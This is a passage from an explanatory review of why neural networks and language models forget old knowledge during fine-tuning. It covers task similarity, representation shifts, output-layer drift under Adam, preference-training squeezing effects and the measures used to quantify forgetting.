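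To check this, they rebuilt each output head to match the current directions of its old features. If the features had only rotated, this should have restored accuracy, but it did so only for the first task and barely helped the others. In a variant without separate heads, overlap was higher and the pattern was somewhat different. The result is tentative, because crosscoders only approximate a network's features and this was one small model, but it suggests that forgetting in a crowded layer need not be caused by the crowding.

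### Why moderately similar tasks interfere most

Similar tasks could interfere less, because they agree, or more, because they use the same parts of the network. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found both effects in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. When they trained a network to tell two animals or two objects apart and then trained it on a new pair, it forgot less if the new pair was the same kind of thing as the first. But when they first trained a network on two animals and two objects together, training it on two new objects damaged the old object classes more than the old animal classes.

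The two results are consistent if forgetting is worst when the tasks' representations in the network are moderately similar. Training a network only to tell a ship from a truck does not push it to represent animals very differently from objects. Its representations of both kinds of second task are therefore fairly similar to those of the first, and the less similar task causes more forgetting. A network trained on animals and objects together represents them differently, so learning new objects has little effect on its animal classes.

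The linear network from earlier shows why the middle is worst. Suppose training has given it the answer 1 on (1, 0), which leaves its weights at (1, 0). Now train it to answer 1 on a new input of length 1 whose overlap with the old one is c. Its output on the new input is already c, so the error left to correct is 1 − c. The correction moves the old output by c times that amount:

Change in the old output = c(1 − c)

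For (0.6, 0.8), the change is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the old output rises from 1 to 1.24. The change is largest at c = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It is zero at c = 0, because there is no overlap, and at c = 1, because there is no error to correct.

Ramasesh and colleagues make the same argument for networks in which only the last layer changes during the second task. They analysed only this case because the layers nearest the output seemed to cause most of the forgetting. In their classifiers, those layers changed most during the second task, and freezing the lowest layers hardly affected how well the network learned it. Resetting the top layers, except the output head, to their earlier values restored much of the accuracy on the first task.

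They then varied the similarity directly by blending images and labels from the first task with those from a dissimilar second task. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate blends. Adding a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task also reduced forgetting, because it made the network more likely to represent unfamiliar images differently.

In another experiment, they trained a network on six broad categories and then replaced the species in two of them, medium-sized and small mammals. Of the other four categories, the network forgot large carnivores most, ahead of vehicles, food containers and electrical devices. An engineer who can test only a few unused behaviours should probably start with those that resemble the new data but call for different answers.

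In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) found the same peak in forgetting at intermediate task similarity, using a model they could analyse exactly. A fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs, and a "student" network learns to reproduce the labels. The student then switches to a second teacher. In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit, and the student has two, with separate output weights for each task. Task similarity is the cosine between the teachers' input weights. The peak appeared even though the student had enough capacity to match both teachers perfectly.

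In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) traced this to what happens to the student's hidden units. After the first task, one unit matches the first teacher and the other is almost idle. Training on the second task can re-use the matched unit, activate the idle one, or do some of both:

- If the teachers are identical, the student mostly re-uses the matched unit. This does no lasting harm, because the unit already has the right weights.
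- If the teachers are unrelated, the student activates the idle unit, and the matched one moves only a little before it returns to where it was.
- If the teachers are moderately similar, the matched unit is a partial fit for the new task. Gradient descent turns it towards the second teacher and uses the idle unit to make up the difference, which spoils the student's answers on the first task.

As the tasks become more similar, the matched unit moves faster just after the switch to the second task, but re-using it completely would do less damage to the first. Forgetting depends on both the speed and the potential damage, so it peaks at intermediate similarity. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found a similar tendency in small networks trained on pictures of clothing. They measured each hidden unit's importance to a task by how much the error rose when they turned the unit off. The more similar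 two tasks were, the more the tasks tended to depend on the same units.

It is less clear whether the reuse of single units explains forgetting in large networks, because the same trade-off could occur between groups of units or between individual weights.

Tasks can also be similar in their inputs or in the answers they attach to those inputs. Lee, Goldt and Saxe found that these two kinds of similarity affect forgetting in different and sometimes asymmetrical ways. *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) varies them separately in a linear model. Given how the kernel works, forgetting should be worst when the inputs are similar but the answers differ, because the activation overlap and the remaining errors are then both large.

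### A common shift that hides old facts

If every new input overlaps with every old one by about the same amount, training can move all the old representations in the same direction. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shift can make a network lose most of its old facts and then recover many of them while it trains only on new facts.

Their smallest model stores facts as pairs of a key, which stands for the subject, and an answer. Each key is a vector with a part common to all facts and a part of its own:

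k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is the common direction, e_i is a random direction for fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, the common part might come from the wording that all questions about hometowns share. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix W₁ to get a hidden representation h_i, rescales h_i to a fixed length, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a logit for each possible answer. This rescaling is called normalisation, and Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use it in every block.

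Palit and colleagues divided 32 possible answers into two halves. They first trained the network on two sets of facts, A with answers from one half and B with answers from the other. They then trained it only on new facts with answers from B's half.

Let q_b be the backpropagated error of new fact b at the hidden layer, and n the number of new facts. A gradient step on W₁ moves the hidden representation of an old fact a by

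Δh_a = −η (1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) q_b

This is the activation overlap again, with the keys as the activations. Because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, k_b · k_a is close to α for every pair. In the main simulations, α is 0.5 and keys have 128 numbers, so the overlap typically differs from 0.5 by less than 0.1, and it does so in both directions. Replacing every overlap by α gives

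Δh_a ≈ −η α q̄

where q̄ is the average backpropagated error of the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact a is, so all the old representations move together.

The average error q̄ is large at first because every correct new answer is in B's half of the answers, while the network initially spreads its predictions for unfamiliar keys over both halves. Correcting the error on any new fact therefore means moving probability into B's half. The corrections towards particular answers differ from fact to fact and mostly cancel in the average.

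The shift raises the logits of answers in B's half for all the old facts. Suppose that, for a fact in A, the network gives the correct answer a logit of 5, the other answers in A's half 2, and those in B's half 1. Adding 5 to the logits in B's half brings them to 6, so the network now gets the fact wrong, although the correct answer still ranks first within A's half. In the simulation, accuracy on A fell to 17%, but the correct answer still ranked first within A's half for 93% of A's facts. This mostly didn't happen to facts in B, because the shift raised the logits of all the answers in B's half together.

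### How normalisation withdraws the shift

Normalisation fixes the length of each representation, so as the common shift grows, the part that distinguishes one fact from another has to shrink. Let s be the size of the shift, σ the size of a fact's own part, and d the number of hidden units. After normalisation, the two parts have sizes

√d · s/√(s² + σ²) and √d · σ/√(s² + σ²)

When s increases, the common part grows at a rate of √d σ²/(s² + σ²)^(3/2), and the fact's own part shrinks at a rate of √d sσ/(s² + σ²)^(3/2). Whether this lowers the loss depends on how well each part predicts the new answers. Palit and colleagues measure this with two margins, m_common and m_own, which say how strongly each part favours the correct answer over the network's current prediction, averaged over the new facts. With some simplification, gradient descent then changes the shift at the rate

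ds/dt = α√d · σ(σ m_common − s m_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

At first, m_common is positive because the shift moves predictions into the correct half. m_common soon falls to almost zero, since the shift can't select an answer within that half. Meanwhile, m_own is negative because the new facts' own parts still favour wrong answers. Shrinking those parts lowers the loss, so s keeps growing.

As the network learns the individual new facts, m_own becomes positive. A large shift now weakens the parts that give the correct answers, so gradient descent reduces the shift. The old facts' representations contain the same shift, so it shrinks there too, and the network answers many of the old facts correctly again without further training on them.

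The delay occurs because the two parts learn at different speeds. What the new facts have in common enters every representation with weight α = 0.5, whereas a single fact's error enters its own representation with weight 1/n = 1/128. A fuller version of the equation, using the margins measured during training, reproduced the size of the shift to within 1% of its range.

Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = α m_common, which has no term to reverse the shift. In the simulation, the collapse was permanent. Replacing normalisation with a threshold function that sets negative values to zero didn't restore the facts either.

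### The slow erosion that remains

The approximation ignores small differences between key overlaps, but these also move the representations of old facts. Each one drifts towards the answers of new facts with similar keys. When the network got a fact in A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact. Unlike the common shift, this drift has no term that reverses it, so it builds up as long as the new facts produce errors. The network also gradually forgets the facts in B this way.

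Palit and colleagues separated the two effects by deleting the part of the change in W₁ that acts on the common direction μ. When accuracy on A was at its lowest, this raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same deletion raised accuracy from 55% to 91%, and erosion caused the remaining 9-point loss.

Deleting that part of the update at every training step prevented the early collapse, but accuracy on A after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% under ordinary training. Preventing the early collapse may therefore do nothing to reduce the lasting damage.

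The result also depends on the new answers all coming from one half of the vocabulary. When Palit and colleagues drew them from the whole vocabulary, the old representations still moved together almost as far. But the movement favoured B's half only a tenth as much, and performance on A declined gradually rather than collapsing. So a large shared movement of representations can do little harm if it doesn't favour one group of answers over another.

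### Tests in Transformers and a pretrained language model

Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with an eight-layer Transformer trained on invented biographies. It learned facts about two groups of 2,000 people and then about 500 new people, whose answers came from the same half of the possible answers as the second group's. When recall of the first group's facts was lowest, the model recalled 12% of them, but for 86% of that group's facts it still ranked the correct answer first within its half.

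They then measured the average change in the old facts' logits for each kind of question, such as birthplace or employer, and subtracted it. With this correction, accuracy on the old facts no longer collapsed and only declined slowly. In a second Transformer, which had the additional layers that standard language models have, accuracy fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and later declined slowly to 75%. Subtracting the average change when accuracy was lowest raised it from 53% to 99%. When the new answers came from both halves, the same model's accuracy fell only to 94% after 1,000 steps.

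Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point in the first Transformer from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. This fits the claim that recovery starts when the model learns the individual facts. With only 125 new people, the lowest point came when the model had learned 89% of the new facts, so the 36% to 44% range isn't a general threshold.

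These Transformers were built to meet the model's conditions. A stricter test used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters that had learned its facts from ordinary text. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 of these facts while fine-tuning OLMo on new ones in two runs. One run used invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, and the other used real products and their manufacturers.

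Palit and colleagues edited the weights because old facts in a pretrained model come in many different wordings, so there is no single average shift to subtract. Any change to a matrix is a sum of pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. They removed the largest piece from the change in each of 112 weight matrices because they thought it carried most of the common shift.

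| New facts | Step | Old facts, trained model | Old facts, after edit | New facts, trained model | New facts, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Before fine-tuning, accuracy on the old facts was 87%. Removing an equally large random piece of the update did not change accuracy on those facts, so the recovery wasn't simply due to a smaller update.

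The edit also removed much of what the model had learned about the new facts, so it may have merely undone some of the training. For real products, Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing edited and ordinary models with the same accuracy on the new facts. At 34% accuracy, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary model 73%. At 66%, the gap was smaller, 79% against 72%. The edit therefore recovered old facts that stopping training earlier would not have saved.

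Ordinary training brought back some of the old facts only in the run with invented people. With real products, old facts kept declining even after the model had learned every new one. Palit and colleagues think this is because an invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, whereas a car model suggests a car maker. What the products have in common therefore continues to help the model choose the right answer, so gradient descent does not reverse the shift. If so, the regularities that make new facts easier to learn can also keep old facts hidden. However, the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and they tested only one pretrained model. They also did not repeat on OLMo the control with answers spread over the whole vocabulary, so the evidence that the concentration of new answers causes the collapse is weaker for that model.

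## How the output layer and the optimiser move parameters the data never used

Palit and colleagues traced much of their models' early collapse to new facts whose answers all came from one half of the vocabulary. A language model's output layer creates a more direct version of this problem. Its weight matrix has one row per token, and almost every training example changes every row, including those for tokens that never appear in the new data. The optimiser largely determines how far those rows move.

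### The push on absent tokens

Let h be the model's final hidden representation of some context, and let w_t be token t's row in the last matrix, its output embedding. The token's logit is z_t = w_t · h, and p_t is its probability after softmax. Let y be the correct next token. The loss changes with each logit at a rate equal to the prediction gap, which is p_y − 1 for the correct token and p_t for any other. Since z_t changes with w_t at the rate h, gradient descent moves the rows by

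Δw_y = η (1 − p_y) h

Δw_t = −η p_t h for every other token t

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.6, "a" 0.399 and "xylophone" 0.001. If "the" is correct, the three rows move by 0.4, −0.399 and −0.001 times ηh. The row for "xylophone" moves away from the context even though the word appears in neither the input nor the answer. If "xylophone" is never the answer in the new data, every example moves its row away from that example's context.

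In another context, with representation h′, this step changes the token's logit by −η p_t (h · h′). Cheng, Huang and colleagues found in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) that inner products between a model's final representations were generally positive. The step therefore tends to lower an absent token's logit in most contexts, including old ones where that token is the right answer.

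A language model also has an input embedding for each token, the vector it looks up when that token appears in the text. If the token is absent, this vector can't affect the output, so its gradient is zero. In the preprint *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) checked this after training five English-centred models on Korean. Between 35% and 51% of the parameters in the input table had never received a gradient, while every parameter in the output table had. Some models use the same table for input and output, so gradients from the output layer also change their input embeddings, even for absent tokens.

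The same push biases image classifiers towards recent classes. While a classifier trains only on new classes, an old class is never the correct answer, so each example tends to lower the old class's logit. This fits Hidekel and Raviv's result, in which the network labelled every old digit as one of the new ones. Separate output heads avoid this competition because the softmax for an old task covers only that task's classes.

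Mixing in a few old images reduces the bias but may not remove it. Suppose the training data have 100 images of a new class for each image of an old one. For images that the network can't tell apart, the loss is lowest when the new class gets 100 times the probability of the old one, a logit gap of 4.6. Han and colleagues cite earlier work attributing the bias to imbalance between tasks, and say that further training of language models lacks such an explicit imbalance. But a Korean corpus in which most English tokens never occur seems to create a similar imbalance.

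### How Adam enlarges small gradients

With plain gradient descent, a token with a probability of one in a million gets a very small push. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, mostly removes this protection. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the parameter by

Δθ = −η m / (√v + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero and is normally 10⁻⁸. If the gradient has the same value g at every step, m settles at g and √v settles at |g|. The size of the step is then η|g| / (|g| + ε), where η is the learning rate, so it hardly depends on |g| unless |g| is close to ε or smaller.

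| Size of a constant gradient | Share of full step, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Share of full step, ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 50% | 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.99% | 50% |
| 10⁻² | almost 100% | 99% |

A gradient that keeps changing sign averages out in m, Adam's running average of gradients, but not in v, its running average of squared gradients, so the parameter moves little. Adam takes large steps when gradients are consistent, even if they are tiny. An absent token's gradient is tiny but very consistent, because every example pushes the token's row in the output layer away from that example's context vector, and these vectors point in broadly similar directions.

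Han and colleagues measured how far parameters travelled over 120 steps in three models. Groups of parameters whose √v differed at least a hundredfold travelled distances that differed by little more than a factor of two. In the group with the smallest √v, 67 to 90% of the distance was net movement in one direction, compared with 25 to 43% in the group with the largest. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ shortened the path of the smallest-√v group by a factor of 48 to 189, and that of the largest-√v group by a factor of less than 2. These groups covered the whole model, so the measurement doesn't isolate the output layer.

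In the example with three words, the movements 0.4, −0.399 and −0.001 add up to zero, as they always do under plain gradient descent, because the probabilities sum to one. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, therefore leaves the average output embedding where it started, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. Adam divides each row's gradient by a different √v, so the movements no longer cancel and the average shifts. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also found that v is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs, so Adam enlarges the updates for rare tokens most.

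To test this, they trained small language models from scratch. With ordinary Adam, the average of all the embeddings was 63 to 82% as long as a typical single embedding. When all the tokens shared one value of v, it was 1 to 3% as long. They were studying embedding quality, not forgetting. A shift common to every row would add the same amount to every logit and leave the probabilities unchanged, so forgetting requires absent tokens to move differently from those in the new data.

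*Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) compared optimisers and found that Adam was particularly prone to forgetting, RMSProp (which also divides by a running gradient size) forgot a lot too, and plain gradient descent did best overall. It recommended avoiding Adam where forgetting is likely. That isn't very practical for language models, which most engineers train with Adam because it works better and more reliably. But an engineer can keep Adam and change how it treats one layer.

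### Movement without a gradient

Momentum can move a parameter after its gradient has become zero. Adam's average m typically keeps 90% of its value at each step, and v keeps 99.9%. If a constant gradient suddenly becomes zero, the parameter therefore keeps moving, by a total distance of about nine full steps.

The effect is larger for a token that is absent for thousands of steps and then appears in a single batch. Its input embedding has v = 0 until then, so the one gradient g gives m = 0.1g and √v ≈ 0.032|g|. The first step is about 3.2 times the learning rate, and the total movement is about 32 times the learning rate. About 90% of that movement happens in later steps, whose batches don't contain the token. An engineer who wants to freeze a parameter partway through a run has to stop its updates, because the optimiser can keep moving it after its gradient is set to zero.

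If the optimiser starts afresh, a parameter whose gradient is zero at every step never builds up momentum. AdamW can still move it by weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, 10,000 steps shrink the weight to (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000 ≈ 0.905 of its original size. The input embedding of a word that never appears in the new data would shrink by this much, however important the word is to the old task.

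Weight decay has a small effect in short runs. Han and colleagues turned it off in two models, and forgetting hardly changed in one of them. In the other, their remedy (a larger ε) helped by a different amount with decay than without it, but the difference changed sign when they added three more runs of each kind, so it was probably noise.

Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, can change a network even with a learning rate of zero. During training, a batch-normalisation layer takes each unit's activations, subtracts their average over the current batch and divides by their standard deviation. It also updates running averages of these two statistics and uses those running averages after training. A common setting keeps 90% of the old running average at each step, so after 22 batches of new data only about 10% of the original average remains.

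Suppose a unit had an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the old data, and has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on the new data. An old input that activates the unit at 3 used to be normalised to (3 − 2)/1 = 1. Once the running statistics have drifted to the new values, it becomes (3 − 5)/2 = −1. If the next layer sets negative values to zero, the old signal disappears even though no weight has changed. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent this, but keeping the normalisation layer in test mode during fine-tuning does. Most language models avoid the problem because they normalise each token's representation separately and keep no running statistics.

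### Freezing one group of parameters at a time

To find out how much forgetting the push on absent tokens causes, Han and colleagues trained six language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and computer code. In Pythia-410M the loss rose by 0.66, which means the geometric average of the probability given to the correct next token roughly halved.

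They then repeated the training with one group of parameters frozen at a time and measured how much less the model forgot. They grouped parameters by location (the input embeddings, the output embeddings, or everything between them, which they call the body) and by the size of √v in the original run. They left the smallest model out of the main results because its training collapsed at its usual learning rate. In the other five, freezing the output embeddings with the smallest √v reduced forgetting by 31 to 51% without reducing how much Korean the model learned. In the same range of √v, freezing input embeddings or body parameters changed forgetting by less than 3%.

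That comparison is uneven, because the range covers about three quarters or more of the output table but at most 1.4% of the body. Han and colleagues therefore also froze an equal number of body parameters, starting from those with the smallest √v. This removed between 0.4% and 12.3%.

However, freezing body parameters with larger √v often removed more forgetting than freezing the output embeddings. The table gives the share of forgetting removed, with the change in Korean learning in brackets.

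| Model | Output embeddings with the smallest √v | Most effective range in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31% (+5%) | 56% (−41%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 34% (+2%) | 44% (−24%) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37% (0%) | 57% (−14%) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31% (+2%) | 37% (−9%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51% (+4%) | 27% (−36%) |

So Han and colleagues' conclusion that forgetting "concentrates selectively" in the output embeddings of rare tokens seems too strong. Those embeddings stand out because freezing them doesn't reduce learning, but freezing another range in OLMo's body came close, removing 26% of the forgetting and reducing learning by 1%.

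The amount of forgetting depended on the new data's vocabulary. For each corpus, Han and colleagues measured the share of the old test text made up of tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia-410M this share was 34% with mathematics, 56% with code and 63% with Korean, and the loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The Korean run used a higher learning rate, which by their estimate roughly quadrupled its forgetting, but a quarter of 0.66 would still be the largest increase of the three. The order was the same in the two other models they tested. The share predicts only the order within one model. Across models, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60, below the 0.7 they had set in advance as a pass.

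### A larger ε for the output layer

Because √v is so small in most of the output table, raising ε there stops most of the drift. Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone, so the median output parameter moves less than a thousandth of its normal step. In seven settings with models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this removed 39.4 to 67.9% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean at least as well as without the change. On the second-largest model, the share of forgetting removed grew from 54% to 62% as they extended training from 40 to 160 million tokens.

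These are averages over two or three runs, and the results for Pythia-410M varied widely. Over six runs, the reduction ranged from 4.6 to 46.6%, and the model also learned less Korean in the runs with the smallest reductions.

Freezing the rows of rare tokens worked about as well as changing ε, and so did updating a row only when its token appeared in the batch. In a test on Qwen with a little old data mixed in, freezing a random 96.6% of the rows removed almost as much forgetting as freezing the rarest 96.6% (66% against 68%). But freezing random rows reduced learning by 4.4%, compared with only 0.2% for freezing the rarest.

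A lower loss might just mean better-calibrated probabilities, so Han and colleagues also ran five standard tests of ability on Pythia-6.9B after training it on mathematics. Ordinary training lowered the average score by 3.2 points, and training with a larger ε lowered it by 0.5. This check used a different ε and included some old data, so it doesn't directly confirm the Korean results.

### Why undoing the drift afterwards fails

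Han and colleagues found that a single direction accounted for 66 to 81% of the squared movement of absent tokens' rows, compared with 3 to 13% for common tokens. Subtracting movement in that direction after training recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting. Subtracting all of it left forgetting about the same and damaged the new learning, by 8% in one model and by more than the whole gain in another. When they kept the movement in that direction and removed the rest, forgetting rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4.

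They infer that the rest of the movement compensates for the shared drift, so removing either part afterwards disrupts a balance that formed during training. This is plausible, but it makes the mechanism harder to test, because removing the push that supposedly causes the damage makes no difference. Palit and colleagues did recover many old facts in OLMo 2 1B by removing the largest piece of the weight change, but they edited 112 matrices and tracked a few hundred facts instead of the average loss. Blending all of a model's old and new weights also worked better than Han and colleagues' selective edits. On Qwen, when training included some old data, blending reversed between 11 and 81% of the forgetting and lost 1 to 30% of the new learning.

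### LoRA with a trainable output layer

LoRA freezes a model's original matrices and trains small low-rank additions to them. By default, it does not train the output layer. When Han and colleagues also trained the output layer in a LoRA run on Qwen, forgetting rose 23-fold, from 0.12 to 2.82. Using a larger ε for that layer removed 91% of this.

Qwen uses one table for input and output, and training the output layer separated the two, so the comparison changed two things at once. The separation is an unlikely explanation, though, because TinyLlama already has separate tables and also showed a 16-fold rise. The frozen output layer is only part of the reason LoRA forgets less. The LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. When Han and colleagues froze TinyLlama's output layer and trained everything else at this higher rate without LoRA, the model forgot far more (5.13).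 The low rank must therefore reduce forgetting too, at least at such high rates. Han and colleagues tried only one rank, on two models.

### When the new data bring no new vocabulary

Alpaca is a collection of English instructions and responses, so fine-tuning an English model on it leaves few common tokens without examples. Here the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately, contributed most to forgetting. Freezing them removed 28, 40 and 45% of the forgetting in the three models Han and colleagues tested. Freezing the output embeddings removed 3, 0.3 and 12%, and a larger ε on the output layer removed 15, 6 and 6%.

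Much of the new learning also happens in the MLP layers, so freezing them reduced it by 4 to 15%. Raising ε throughout the body instead removed about a third of the forgetting in both models where they tried it. This didn't reduce the new learning in one model, but reduced it by 7% in the other. A body parameter may serve both the old and new tasks, whereas the output row of a token absent from the new data learns nothing useful from that data.

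With KoAlpaca, a Korean dataset in the same format, the larger ε on the output layer removed 30, 33 and 43% of the forgetting. Some of the other results fit the theory less well. Freezing the entire output layer slightly increased forgetting in the two models with separate tables, although slowing most of it had reduced forgetting. Han and colleagues suggest that the full freeze also stops common tokens' rows from compensating for changes elsewhere. In the same two models, freezing the attention layers removed 43 and 30% of the forgetting with almost no drawback. They say their design can't settle how much attention contributes.

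Their remedy also relies on an optimiser that rescales each parameter separately, so it doesn't carry over to Muon, a newer alternative to Adam.

### Why studies disagree about where forgetting sits

Other researchers have placed forgetting in different parts of a network. Ramasesh and colleagues found it mainly in an image classifier's upper layers. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) attributes forgetting to early attention heads and the middle and later MLP layers of language models. That paper calls for caution because it reports fine-tuning ten closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, with the same AdamW recipe as the open models, but doesn't explain how anyone outside the companies could apply it.

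Lundstrom-Imanov relies mostly on how far weights moved and how much internal representations changed. Neither shows what caused the forgetting. Suppose one weight moves by 0.5 but the old outputs don't depend on it, while another moves by 0.01 and changes an old output by 1. The second weight causes all the forgetting, though the first moved 50 times as far. Distance is especially uninformative with Adam, which takes steps of similar size for weights whose gradients differ greatly. The weights that moved furthest may just be the ones that learned the new task.

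Changes in representations can also show up far from their source, in layers that training left untouched.

Freezing parameters during training gives better evidence, because it shows whether forgetting falls when those parameters can't move. Han and colleagues blame the disagreement largely on correlational measures and include Gu and Feng's *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) among the conflicting studies. This seems unfair, because Gu and Feng also froze parameters. They froze one part of a translation model and trained the rest, then trained only that part.

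Freezing experiments can disagree too. Freezing one layer changes the gradients in all the others, so the shares for different layers can add up to more than 100%. The results also vary with the data, as Alpaca and KoAlpaca show, and a remedy can fail for the same reason. For instance, freezing Qwen's lowest six blocks while it learned Korean made it forget slightly more English and code. Forgetting may not happen in any single place in a language model.

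### Negative gradients and the squeezing effect

Some training methods raise the probability of good responses and lower that of bad ones. Lowering the probability of answer n reverses the softmax gradient. The logit of n falls by η(1 − p_n), and the logit of every other answer i rises by ηp_i, where p_i is its current probability, so the most likely of the other answers gets the largest increase.

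Take four answers with probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1%, and a step of η = 1 applied directly to the logits.

| Answer | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The step against D lowers D's probability by only 0.8 percentage points but raises A's by more than 10, mostly at the expense of B and C, which the step didn't penalise. Ren calls this the squeezing effect. It doesn't occur when the step is against A, the most likely answer, because all the other answers then gain probability.

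Ren studied it in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. People or other models often wrote both responses, so the model being trained may already give the rejected one a very low probability. During DPO, the probabilities of nearly all the responses Ren tracked fell, sometimes including the preferred ones. The lost probability went to the tokens the model already favoured most. The log-probability of a response made of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This may help explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

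Ren's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both responses first, so that the rejected one is less unlikely when DPO starts lowering its probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the effect in models that handle images and text, and attributes it to oversized gradients from rejected responses that are already easy to dismiss. On this account, the problem is not inherent to preference training, and limiting those gradients should help.

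*SPS* (2026) extends the argument to whole responses in reinforcement learning, where penalising unlikely responses concentrates probability on the most likely one. This happens because the gradient also raises the scores of other responses unequally. If only the penalised response's score fell, normalisation would increase the probabilities of all the others in the same proportion.

Reinforcement learning usually combines positive and negative gradients, which can partly cancel. Cheng and colleagues studied GRPO, a method that samples several responses to a prompt, then reinforces the better ones and penalises the worse. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to that implied by their response's reward. To explain this, they measured the activation overlap and error overlap between pairs of tokens at the output layer. For two occurrences of the same token with probabilities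 p and q, the error overlap is (1 − p)(1 − q). This is 0.49 when both are 0.3, but only 0.0025 when both are 0.95. Different tokens usually have an error overlap close to zero.

Coupling is therefore strongest between uncertain occurrences of the same token. When Cheng and colleagues removed such occurrences from an update, the token they were tracking ended up less likely than under the full update in about 75% of cases, compared with 50% when they removed random tokens. So a word that appears in both good and bad responses receives opposing updates that largely cancel.

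The weak coupling that Cheng and colleagues found between different tokens is compatible with Han and colleagues' results. Cheng and colleagues measured single updates on tokens the model had just produced, whereas a token absent from the training data receives a small push at every position in that data, nearly always in the same direction.

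## Measuring what was lost, and whether it was erased or only became unreachable

Two researchers can disagree about how much the same network has forgotten if they use different measures. Han and colleagues measured the rise in loss on old text, while Palit and colleagues counted the old facts that a model still got right. A model's predictions can change a lot before it gives a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 60% before fine-tuning and 45% after it, and the next most likely token has 30% both times. The correct token still ranks first, so accuracy stays the same, but the loss on that token rises from 0.51 to 0.80.

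### Average accuracy, backward transfer and the forgetting measure

Suppose a network learns three tasks in turn, and an engineer tests it after each one on every task it has learned so far.

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 | | |
| Task 2 | 60 | 92 | |
| Task 3 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

The score on task j after training on task i is a(i, j), and the number of tasks is T. Average accuracy is the mean of a(T, 1) through a(T, T), the scores on every task after training on the last one. For three tasks with final scores of 50, 70 and 90, it is (50 + 70 + 90)/3 = 70.

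Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato formalised in 2017, compares each old task's final score with its score just after the network learned it:

BT = [Σ_{j<T} (a(T, j) − a(j, j))] / (T − 1)

Here it is ((50 − 95) + (70 − 92))/2 = −33.5. The usual forgetting measure takes each old task's best earlier score instead, and reverses the sign:

F = [Σ_{j<T} (max_{i<T} a(i, j) − a(T, j))] / (T − 1)

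This gives (45 + 22)/2 = 33.5, because the network performed best on each old task just after learning it. If training on task 2 had raised the task 1 score from 95 to 97, and the last row had stayed the same, the forgetting measure would be 34.5 and backward transfer would still be −33.5.

A network can do well on either of these measures by learning little. One that scored 40 on every task and never lost a point would have a backward transfer of zero, although most people would prefer the network in the table. Average accuracy hides differences between tasks, since final scores of 70, 70 and 70 give the same average as 50, 70 and 90. So it makes sense to report the whole table when there are few enough tasks.

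### Three settings with different questions

Researchers run these tests in three settings, which differ in what the network must infer. In the task-incremental setting, each input comes with a label identifying its task. In the domain-incremental setting, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, and the network receives no task label. In the class-incremental setting, each task adds new answers, and the network must choose among the answers from every task.

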